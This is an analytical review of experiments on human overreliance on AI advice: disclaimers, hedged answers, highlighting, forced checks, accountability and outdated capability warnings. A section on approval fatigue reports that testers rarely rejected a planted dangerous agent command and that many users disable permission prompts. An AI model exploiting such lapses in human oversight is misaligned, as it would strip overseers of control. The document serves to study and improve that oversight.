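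Attitudes and self-assessments are even less direct measures of reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a comparison group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because the comparison group's material also discussed the limitations of AI. An employer who surveyed only the role-players might have attributed their drop in trust to the role-play.

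Clerc and colleagues compared such questionnaires directly with performance. Before the science problems, their students answered questions about generative AI, including whether they knew the limits of ChatGPT and found its answers reliable. The correlation between these answers and the students' final scores was 0.01.

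## Trials of warnings and on-screen reliability signals

Warnings and reliability signals appear beside the AI's answer, so workers don't have to remember them from a briefing. Unlike a fixed warning, a reliability signal changes with the answer.

The difference matters because a fixed warning carries no information about any particular answer. Suppose again that the contracts clerk's chatbot is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If the same warning appears under all 100 answers, each still has a 20% chance of being wrong. The warning may persuade her to check more often, but it doesn't help her choose which answers to check.

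Now suppose the software flags 32 answers, of which 16 are wrong. A flagged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 6%. If she checks only the flagged answers, at 15 minutes each, she can catch 16 of the 20 errors in eight hours, whereas checking everything would take 25. The other four errors have no flag, and she may be less likely to look at them than if there were no flags at all.

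### The same warning on every answer

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a familiar fixed warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three short cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their choice and gave reasons for the other diagnosis. They could then keep or change their answers. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

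The students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut the rate to roughly 8% or raised it to roughly 32%.

The warning also had little reliance to reduce, since the students kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time with or without it. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that another caution could hardly lower their trust. That explanation fits the lie detection experiment, in which an AI's accuracy score changed behavior mainly when people had expected the AI to do better.

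Another possible explanation is that the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses. A student therefore had no strong reason to drop her first choice for an equally defensible one. Because neither diagnosis was wrong, the trial measured reliance and not calibration. Even a large drop in switching would not have shown that the warning helped anyone reject bad advice.

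In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 online participants questions with known answers. Each participant tried two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After answering alone, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could revise their answers. The researchers controlled whether the advice was good or bad, and on the logic questions it was right half the time.

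One group saw the plain advice. The second saw it with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full situation. The third saw it with words highlighted where the model had been uncertain. The fourth saw advice that gave arguments for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves. This last design is a form of friction, included here for comparison.

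The table shows how often people followed AI advice that differed from their first answer, split by whether the advice would have improved that answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving their answer more than halfway toward the AI's number.

| | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
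| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer led people to follow less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more right advice. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.26 to 0.70, while the measure of general caution barely changed.

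That result is surprising because the disclaimer was identical on good and bad advice. It added the least time of the three altered versions, which makes it less likely that it prompted people to reread the question. Bo and colleagues think it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of going along with the AI.

The disclaimer's success on the logic questions could also be luck. It comes from two questions and about 170 decisions in each group. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio of good to bad reliance between plain advice and each of the three alternatives, once for the logic questions and at three thresholds for the jars. This was the only significant improvement among those 12 comparisons (p = 0.04), and one such result could easily arise by chance. On the jars, the disclaimer group followed somewhat less of both good and bad advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly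 between the groups on either task.

The disclaimer may have had another benefit. Among people who followed the AI on the logic questions, those who saw the disclaimer became less confident after following wrong advice than after following right advice. No other group showed this reliably. Across all groups, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. Employers therefore can't rely on staff to notice their mistakes by feeling unsure.

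### Can a disclaimer increase trust?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can create overconfidence, because a chatbot that admits it can be wrong may seem honest and people may trust it more. His evidence is a survey in which 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top.

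Trust ratings were fairly high overall, at 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar does not report a comparison showing that people trusted paragraphs more when they had a disclaimer. The idea that disclaimers raise trust comes from written comments, including one by a person who felt reassured that the AI seemed aware of its limits. Such comments show that some people react this way, but not how many, or whether the reaction outweighs the caution that others feel.

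There is also a problem with Todkar's main question about disclaimers, which asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average answer was 3.40 out of 5 for bold disclaimers and 3.26 for banners, but also 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer. People were evidently rating something other than the influence of a message they had read. The placement of the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference. The survey can't show overreliance, because nobody had to act on the advice.

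The possibility is still worth testing properly, because students in Dzindolet's study trusted a camouflage detector more after learning why it made mistakes. Researchers could randomly show or hide the disclaimer and count how often people accept right and wrong answers in each case.

An employer may also weaken its own warning by promoting the tool. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that organizations that post a disclaimer often promote the same tool as reliable or already vetted. They study AI that provides information on an organization's behalf, including tools that answer employees' questions. If the clerk's firm launches its assistant with an email calling it "our trusted contracts expert", she has reason to think that somebody has checked its answers, despite the disclaimer under the chat box.

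Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organizations to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They favor messages about where a tool tends to fail. They also distinguish three things that researchers often conflate: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so when a warning failed, they could not show whether people ignored it, became suspicious but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

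The verdict on general warnings is reasonable but rests on few trials. One is the medical student experiment, with its ambiguous cases. In another, by Spearing and others, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims an AI had written.

The evidence for targeted messages is weaker than the review by Blanchard and colleagues suggests. Cabrera's descriptions of AI behavior clearly helped with only one of the six types of case they covered, although the review credits them with better reliance across all three of his tasks. No study in the review compared how people scrutinize answers on different kinds of content, such as prices and product descriptions, although staff would have to vary their scrutiny in this way to follow a guide that lists strengths and weaknesses.

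### When the warning becomes familiar

People tend to stop noticing a message they see constantly, which psychologists call habituation. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk alerts that appear while people use ChatGPT or Claude, cites earlier computer security research in which users paid less attention to repeated warnings and complied with them less. It recommends limiting redundant alerts and letting people control how often alerts appear.

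Bo and colleagues describe a related process, alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If the clerk's chatbot is right 80% of the time, four out of five warnings appear under a correct answer. Each time she checks one of these answers, she spends 15 minutes and finds nothing wrong. She may learn that the warning is not worth acting on, even while she still sees it. She would learn this faster with a more accurate chatbot, because even fewer of its warnings would appear under an error.

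The experiments above were too short to measure either process. Kiyak's students saw the warning in three cases, and Bo's participants saw the disclaimer four times in a session that typically lasted under ten minutes. A clerk who asks 40 questions a day would see such a disclaimer 200 times in her first week. Bo and colleagues expect fixed disclaimers to work best for new users and short interactions, so their result on the logic questions may be close to the most such a message can achieve.

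Todkar infers habituation from participants' ratings of the AI paragraphs, where they reported slightly less influence with a banner (3.11) than with no disclaimer (3.12). A difference of 0.01 on a five-point scale is too small to support this. Participants also rated only about ten paragraphs each, and he did not compare their early ratings with their later ones.

The constant "Verify" label in Skitka's flight simulator made no difference to errors, and it comes closer to a long series of warnings. But she reported errors for the whole session, so her results don't show whether the label had an effect at first that then faded. To measure that, an employer would have to plant known errors at intervals over several weeks, or log how often staff open the source document, and compare the first days with the later ones. *Safety Nudges* also calls for longer field studies. Its own design would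 make fading hard to detect, because everyone used the chatbot first without visible alerts and then with them, so any change between the two periods could have had other causes.

### Highlighting doubtful words

People will probably take longer to start ignoring a signal that appears only on some answers, provided that it is informative. The highlighting in Bo's experiment was a signal of this kind. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. The researchers marked a token in red if its probability was below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

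This measures how probable the model rated its next word, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model may split the probability between "about" and "roughly" in a correct sentence, and give a high probability to a wrong number. If the clerk's chatbot has found "sixty days" in clause 14 but missed the amendment, it may give "sixty" a very high probability, and the software would leave the error unmarked.

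The participants learned what the colors meant but not how the software had chosen them. On the logic questions, they followed wrong advice less often than people given plain advice (38% compared with 56%), but they also followed right advice less often (52% compared with 66%), although the second difference was not statistically significant. This looks largely like general caution. On the jar task, the highlighting barely changed how often they moved more than halfway toward the AI's number, but it made them less willing to adopt helpful numbers in full.

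People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice, and it gave them less confidence, although the underlying advice was the same. Bo and colleagues suggest that people might use highlighting better with training. A written guide could provide some of that training by explaining what a signal measures and which errors it will miss.

### Doubt expressed in words

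Software can also express doubt in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 online participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants were given answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and half of them were right. Participants could open the linked sources or search the internet themselves.

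One group saw only plain answers. A second group saw first-person hedges on half the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third saw impersonal hedges on half the answers, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong. In this respect it was like a fixed warning that appears half the time. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's, as estimated with the researchers' statistical model. The row for people without AI shows how often they reached the same answers on their own.

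| | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In both groups, people agreed with fewer wrong answers when the AI hedged. Agreement with right answers fell by only three points with the first-person hedge, compared with almost 12 with the impersonal one. Kim and colleagues did not plan this breakdown in advance, and it covers only eight questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. In their planned comparison, people in the first-person group got significantly more questions right overall than people whose AI never hedged (72.8% compared with 63.9%). The impersonal group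 got 67.9% right, which was not a significant improvement.

A random hedge can prompt people to look for errors, which may improve discrimination even though the hedge doesn't show which answers are wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. The search could show them whether the AI was right. The researchers had asked Bo's participants not to consult other sources. This may be why doubt led to better answers in the experiment that allowed searches, but mostly to more caution in Bo's. It also matches the earlier contrast between the Berlin students, who could check readings, and the Cameron students, who could only look again at a slide.

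People who saw hedged answers still did no better than people with no AI, who answered 74.2% of questions correctly. Nearly everyone in the no-AI group searched the internet. The AI search engine was wrong half the time, which makes this a harsh test for any AI tool, but the result shows that the hedges reduced errors the tool had caused.

The first-person hedges also lowered people's intention to use the system in future, which averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the AI that never hedged. Beliefs about how trustworthy the system was did not differ significantly. Most people who saw hedges thought the system could not find or settle on an answer, but a few thought it was trying to seem more human or avoid liability, and someone who reads a hedge as a legal formality has little reason to open a source.

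Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a trivia answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

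All the shares are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the order of similar phrases could easily change in a larger study. The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be due to chance. People respond strongly to expressed confidence, which helps them only if the confidence is justified. Kim and colleagues cite research from that period showing that language models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly.

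### When the signal is wrong

A signal can cast doubt on a right answer or fail to mark a wrong one. The random hedges in Kim's experiment did both, so the results give some idea of how much harm each error does.

Casting doubt on right answers did little harm in the first-person group and more in the impersonal group, but right answers are much more common in everyday work than in that experiment. Taking the estimates at face value, a first-person hedge reduces matches with the AI by 3.0 points if the answer is right and by 8.4 points if it is wrong. If hedges are placed at random, the gains therefore outweigh the losses only when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. When a tool is more accurate than these break-even points, hedges help only if they fall on wrong answers more often than they would at random.

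The second failure worries safety researchers more, because people may take an unmarked answer as approved. Kim's results show no sign of this for wrong answers. The impersonal group agreed with 67.2% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, almost exactly the rate among people whose AI never hedged, and the first-person group agreed with fewer. But participants had only eight questions to learn what a missing hedge meant. A clerk who has seen the flags prove right for months might reasonably stop checking unflagged answers, and would then accept the four unflagged errors in every 100.

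Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which Steyvers and others adjusted a language model's expressed confidence to match its real accuracy more closely. People then became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This result is expected if people follow expressed confidence, and it makes the quality of the signal more important than its color or position on the screen.

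### A score or the evidence

To use even an accurate reliability signal, a worker has to trust the tool's account of itself. Another approach is to show the evidence beside the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. Its 208 online participants acted as fact-checkers, with an AI that judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could click to open the two documents the AI had used. They then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers varied the AI's certainty and whether it was correct.

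Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

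These results rest partly on what people said they found useful, which can differ from what they did. In Kim's experiment, people said they had based about two-thirds of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant reported assuming the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

In early trial sessions of Warren and colleagues' task, people had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true. They often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, because with enough time and the source in front of them, they had little need for a certainty score. To make them engage with the AI, the researchers set a limit of five minutes for each claim and changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict.

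The clerk would probably also do better if her screen showed clause 14 and both amendments instead of a percentage. Evidence can still mislead if it is incomplete or only seems relevant, as Chanda and colleagues found with physicians and citations. If the assistant quotes clause 14 accurately but leaves out the amendments, she will get the wrong notice period.

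## Trials of forced checks, delays and accountability

Workers can ignore a warning or a highlighted word, but a required step or delay is harder to skip. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Their designers usually assume that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Judging each recommendation takes effort, so people tend to form a general impression of a tool and quickly follow its advice. A forcing function is meant to interrupt them and prompt slower thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these measures to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

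The contracts clerk's software could add friction in four main ways when she asks about the notice period:

- Answering first: she enters her own answer before she sees the chatbot's. If the two differ, she has a reason to look again.
- Waiting: the chatbot's answer appears after 30 seconds, and she may start reading clause 14 in the meantime.
- Asking: the answer stays hidden until she clicks a button, so she may try the question herself.
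- Confirming specific points: she can't copy the answer until she has ticked that she read clause 14 and both amendments.

Asking a worker to confirm specific points is the only one of these measures that directs her to the evidence. But someone has to know in advance which points matter, and the worker can tick a box without reading anything.

### Answering first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the other three designs with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

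Participants each tried two designs, picked at random. Some designs added friction, and others showed the AI's suggestion immediately or gave no AI help. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
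| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Friction cut overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the meals that the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Friction also made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly on about 72% of meals without friction and 67% with it. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, this small loss canceled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong.

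Accepting every suggestion would have led to the correct choice 75% of the time, so participants were rejecting too much good advice even before the friction. *An Experimental Comparison* describes stricter friction as improving decisions while reducing usability, but in this experiment decisions improved only when the AI was wrong.

People rated the designs with friction as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted and liked a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. An employer who chose the design staff preferred could therefore end up with the one that produces the most overreliance. The results for the three kinds of friction did not differ significantly, so the experiment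 gives no basis for ranking them.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Friction reduced the share who followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the second drop was not significant. The researchers conclude that friction mostly helps people who already like to think hard and could widen the gap between them and others, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to remove rose by about as much in both groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The benefits differed mainly in the harder task of also finding the best replacement. Only people high in need for cognition trusted and liked the designs with friction significantly less.

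### Withholding help can backfire

Friction has not always reduced overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of friction failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Results with language models are also mixed. In Bo's experiment, leaving the answer out of the advice made people rely less on wrong advice about the logic questions. In the jar task, it also made them follow far less of the helpful advice, probably because the missing number was its most useful part.

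*AI Watchdog* reports a similar problem with showing partial solutions. People who saw part of an AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution relied on them least. The same review cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This suggests that a forced step should make checking easier. For example, the clerk can use a 30-second delay to check the answer if her software opens clause 14 and the amendments beside it, but she may read her email if it shows only a loading message.

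### Marking likely errors for professionals

A team from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested a more directed form of friction on professionals doing familiar work. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the experiment, which included 140 Accenture researchers (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT drafts and the prompts that produced them, and could use as much of each draft as they liked and consult any other source.

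The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. The first had no highlighting. The second marked possibly false statements in orange and listed in blue anything the prompt had asked for but the draft had left out. The third added purple highlighting to text that matched the prompt and other sources, and so was probably correct.

People without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with it. The difference was larger for omissions. People found 17% of them without highlighting, 54% with orange and blue highlighting, and 48% when the software also marked correct text in purple. People took 43% and 61% longer on the two summaries with all three colors than with no highlighting. With only orange and blue, the extra time was not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment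 could have missed a moderate delay.

The result for omissions is unusual, because none of Skitka's briefings reduced omission errors. Here the software listed what was missing, but it could only list things that the prompt had requested. If the clerk asks for "any unusual terms" and the chatbot leaves out the January renewal clause, comparing the answer with her prompt won't reveal the omission.

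The experiment also assumed a very good error detector. The highlighting tool was hypothetical, and the researchers made the highlights using a mix of algorithms and human judgment. The colors pointed to particular problems, so the experiment tested a reliability signal as much as friction. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report results for them separately, so readers can't tell whether people checked the whole draft more carefully or only fixed the text highlighted in orange. The article also doesn't report how often people removed correct text.

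After the task, the three groups gave almost the same answers when asked if they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, takes this to mean that people overestimated their ability to find errors. But showing that would require comparing each person's rating with their performance. The answers fit a simpler explanation, that people used the highlights without learning anything they could apply once the highlights were gone.

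### When a check blocks the right decision

The most forceful kind of friction stops a person from going ahead at all, and a hospital trial shows how this can go wrong. Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to either standard practice or a prescribing alert that was very hard to override. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. It followed a fixed rule and involved no AI.

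Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the hard-to-override alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. Penn Medicine reports that a university review board nevertheless stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received a drug late. Two had waited for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, but none were harmed.

The alert stopped roughly 85 more orders than standard practice would have, so the delays were rare by comparison. But the trial counted every abandoned order as a success, even when the patient needed both drugs. Its main result therefore doesn't distinguish good judgment from general caution, and a test of overreliance that uses only wrong AI answers has the same weakness. The review board learned about the delays only because the researchers also monitored what happened to patients.

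Most prescribing alerts have done better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported improved prescribing. But one reported that surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic use in heart surgery.

An employer who blocks staff from using AI output until they complete a check needs to let them bypass the block in urgent cases. If the bypass is too easy, people will use it routinely.

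### When approval becomes automatic

AI agents have made this problem common because many of them ask for permission before they act. By default, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

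According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe.

A better test is whether people stop a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

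Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. The decline over the session is consistent with fatigue, but testers who saw 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who saw five. The comparison between the testers and the automated check also omits how often each stopped safe commands. Even with these limitations, required approval is a weak safeguard if it catches only one dangerous command in seven.

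Approval is likely to become automatic when requests are frequent, problems are rare and checking takes much longer than clicking. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and each took 30 seconds to read properly, a careful user would spend more than eight hours reading for each dangerous request she caught. If she clicked without reading, nearly every session would still go well, and she would get no sign that she was taking a risk.

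*Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which even a fully rational worker delegates too much and checks too little, from her employer's point of view, because she bears the effort of checking while the employer judges only the outcome. In the model, two workers who differ only slightly in how well they can verify output can do very different amounts of checking. Telling staff to take approvals seriously would not change the effort that checking takes.

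People also switch off checks when they can. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off Claude Code's permission requests or told it to stop asking about a type of system command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

Users were much more demanding when Claude Code showed them plans for whole tasks, and rejected 39% of them. Some of the rejected plans were probably fine, since a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind. But users see plans less often than commands and are more likely to have an opinion about a plan. For the clerk, reviewing plans would mean approving a one-page list of the agent's planned steps for a contract instead of every file it opens.

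Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving the strongest friction for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes how Accenture does something like this with its own AI projects. Project owners answer four questions about risk, and only the riskier projects go through extra checks. Accenture's chief responsible AI officer says this has a net benefit, but gives no data on errors.

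### Answering for the result

Accountability gives a worker a motive to make the checks that friction would force her to make. A clerk who expects to explain a missed deadline to her manager has a reason to open the amendments even if the software doesn't make her.

Early experiments suggested that accountability could reduce automation bias. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability on two groups of participants and reported benefits among those who felt accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later made some students in a flight simulator accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students showed less automation bias.

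In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountable students may have been better at catching the aid's mistakes, but the experiment was small.

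Professionals responded less to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flights at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The experiment didn't assign that feeling, though, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

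### When an evaluator can see the reliance

What a worker expects to answer for also matters. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could switch to it. A human resources (HR) specialist would rate them, and the ratings would influence who got a second job at double the pay.

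All the workers knew that the specialist would see their accuracy, and two-thirds also knew that she would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in another session with the same AI.

| | Reliance hidden from the evaluator | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% of images | 26.2% |
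| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also got no better at choosing when to switch to the AI's answer. In a simulation, Almog randomly canceled 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. Those workers' accuracy gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible. Visibility therefore made workers more cautious about switching in general.

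All of these workers had read in an accurate capability statement that the AI was right 85% of the time, might do well on images that people find difficult, and sometimes missed easy ones. No worker was as accurate alone as the AI. They still rejected more good advice when someone was watching.

Almog explains this with a simple model. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever she is less confident in her own answer than in the AI's. A worker who also expects a penalty for switching will switch only when her confidence is below κ − λ, where κ is the chance that the AI is right and λ is the expected penalty per switch, measured in correct answers.

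Almog estimated such a penalty by asking returning workers to rate other workers' records. The raters' pay depended partly on the accuracy of a highly rated worker, but they still marked people down for using the AI. Three extra switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, which makes λ about 0.36. With κ at 0.85, a worker who expected the same treatment would switch only if she was less than 49% sure of her own answer. If she was between 49% and 85% sure, she would keep her answer even though the AI's was more likely to be right.

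Almog also tried to reassure some workers by telling them that the HR specialist already knew about their strong records, but they cut their reliance just as much as the others. Some said the reassurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

An employer who tracks how often staff accept AI suggestions could cause the same problem, even when trying to encourage careful use. The AI in Almog's study was better than the workers, so their caution did harm. With a poor tool, the same pressure might help, but only by making people reject more suggestions, both good and bad.

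### Calling the AI an employee

Accountability can weaken if a worker feels that the AI is responsible for its own work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers and found that 23% worked for organizations that listed AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. In an experiment, managers then had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents, either job descriptions or budgets. They read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex, but the drafts were identical.

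Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the labels made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Wiles and colleagues did find differences among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their charts:

| | AI tool | Change with the "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
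| Responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The review score combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their flags that were real errors. The human employee label did not produce this pattern, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain it. Wiles and colleagues think managers treated the AI employee's work as someone else's to pass along, although the AI can't face consequences for a mistake.

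This result needs to be replicated before employers rely on it. The subgroup probably had about 190 managers, or around 60 for each label, and the researchers plotted the effects with 90% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The AI tool's description said managers had only recently started using it, while ALEX-3's said it had been on their team for six months. Managers may have checked the tool's drafts more carefully because it was new to them.

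BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers in which calling the AI an employee led them to find 18% fewer errors, but it doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a minority of them.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that organizations name a person responsible for each agent's work and set standards for reviewing it, so that managers don't request another review instead of doing their own. They did not test either measure.

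## When the AI improves and the guidance stays the same

A capability statement describes a tool as it was when somebody tested it. The maker may change the tool within months, but the statement stays the same until someone rewrites it. Staff who follow the outdated statement may then check the wrong things.

### A warning about mathematics

Warnings that language models were bad at mathematics were common in 2023 and 2024. *Departmental Use of generative AI and related tools Statement* (2023), written for students by the London School of Economics mathematics department, says that ChatGPT's answers to the department's exercises would "at present" typically get failing grades. In undated advice to businesses, the analyst firm Bloor Research put a chatbot's chance of correctly multiplying two five-digit numbers at roughly 10%.

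By late 2026, the warning was badly out of date. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score had been about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

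Suppose the contracts clerk's guide still rules out using the chatbot's calculations. If the chatbot got 10 in 100 right, following that rule would help her avoid 90 errors, though she would lose 10 correct answers. If it now gets 98 right, she avoids only two errors and loses 98 correct answers, which is under-reliance. Redoing all 100 calculations at five minutes each would take her more than eight hours, and she might well make more than two mistakes herself.

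Her employer can't simply reverse the warning, though. The firm may use a cheaper or older model than the ones that set records. Proving a theorem is also a different task from finding the right notice period in a contract with two amendments, so the line about misread figures could still be true even after the line about mathematics has become outdated.

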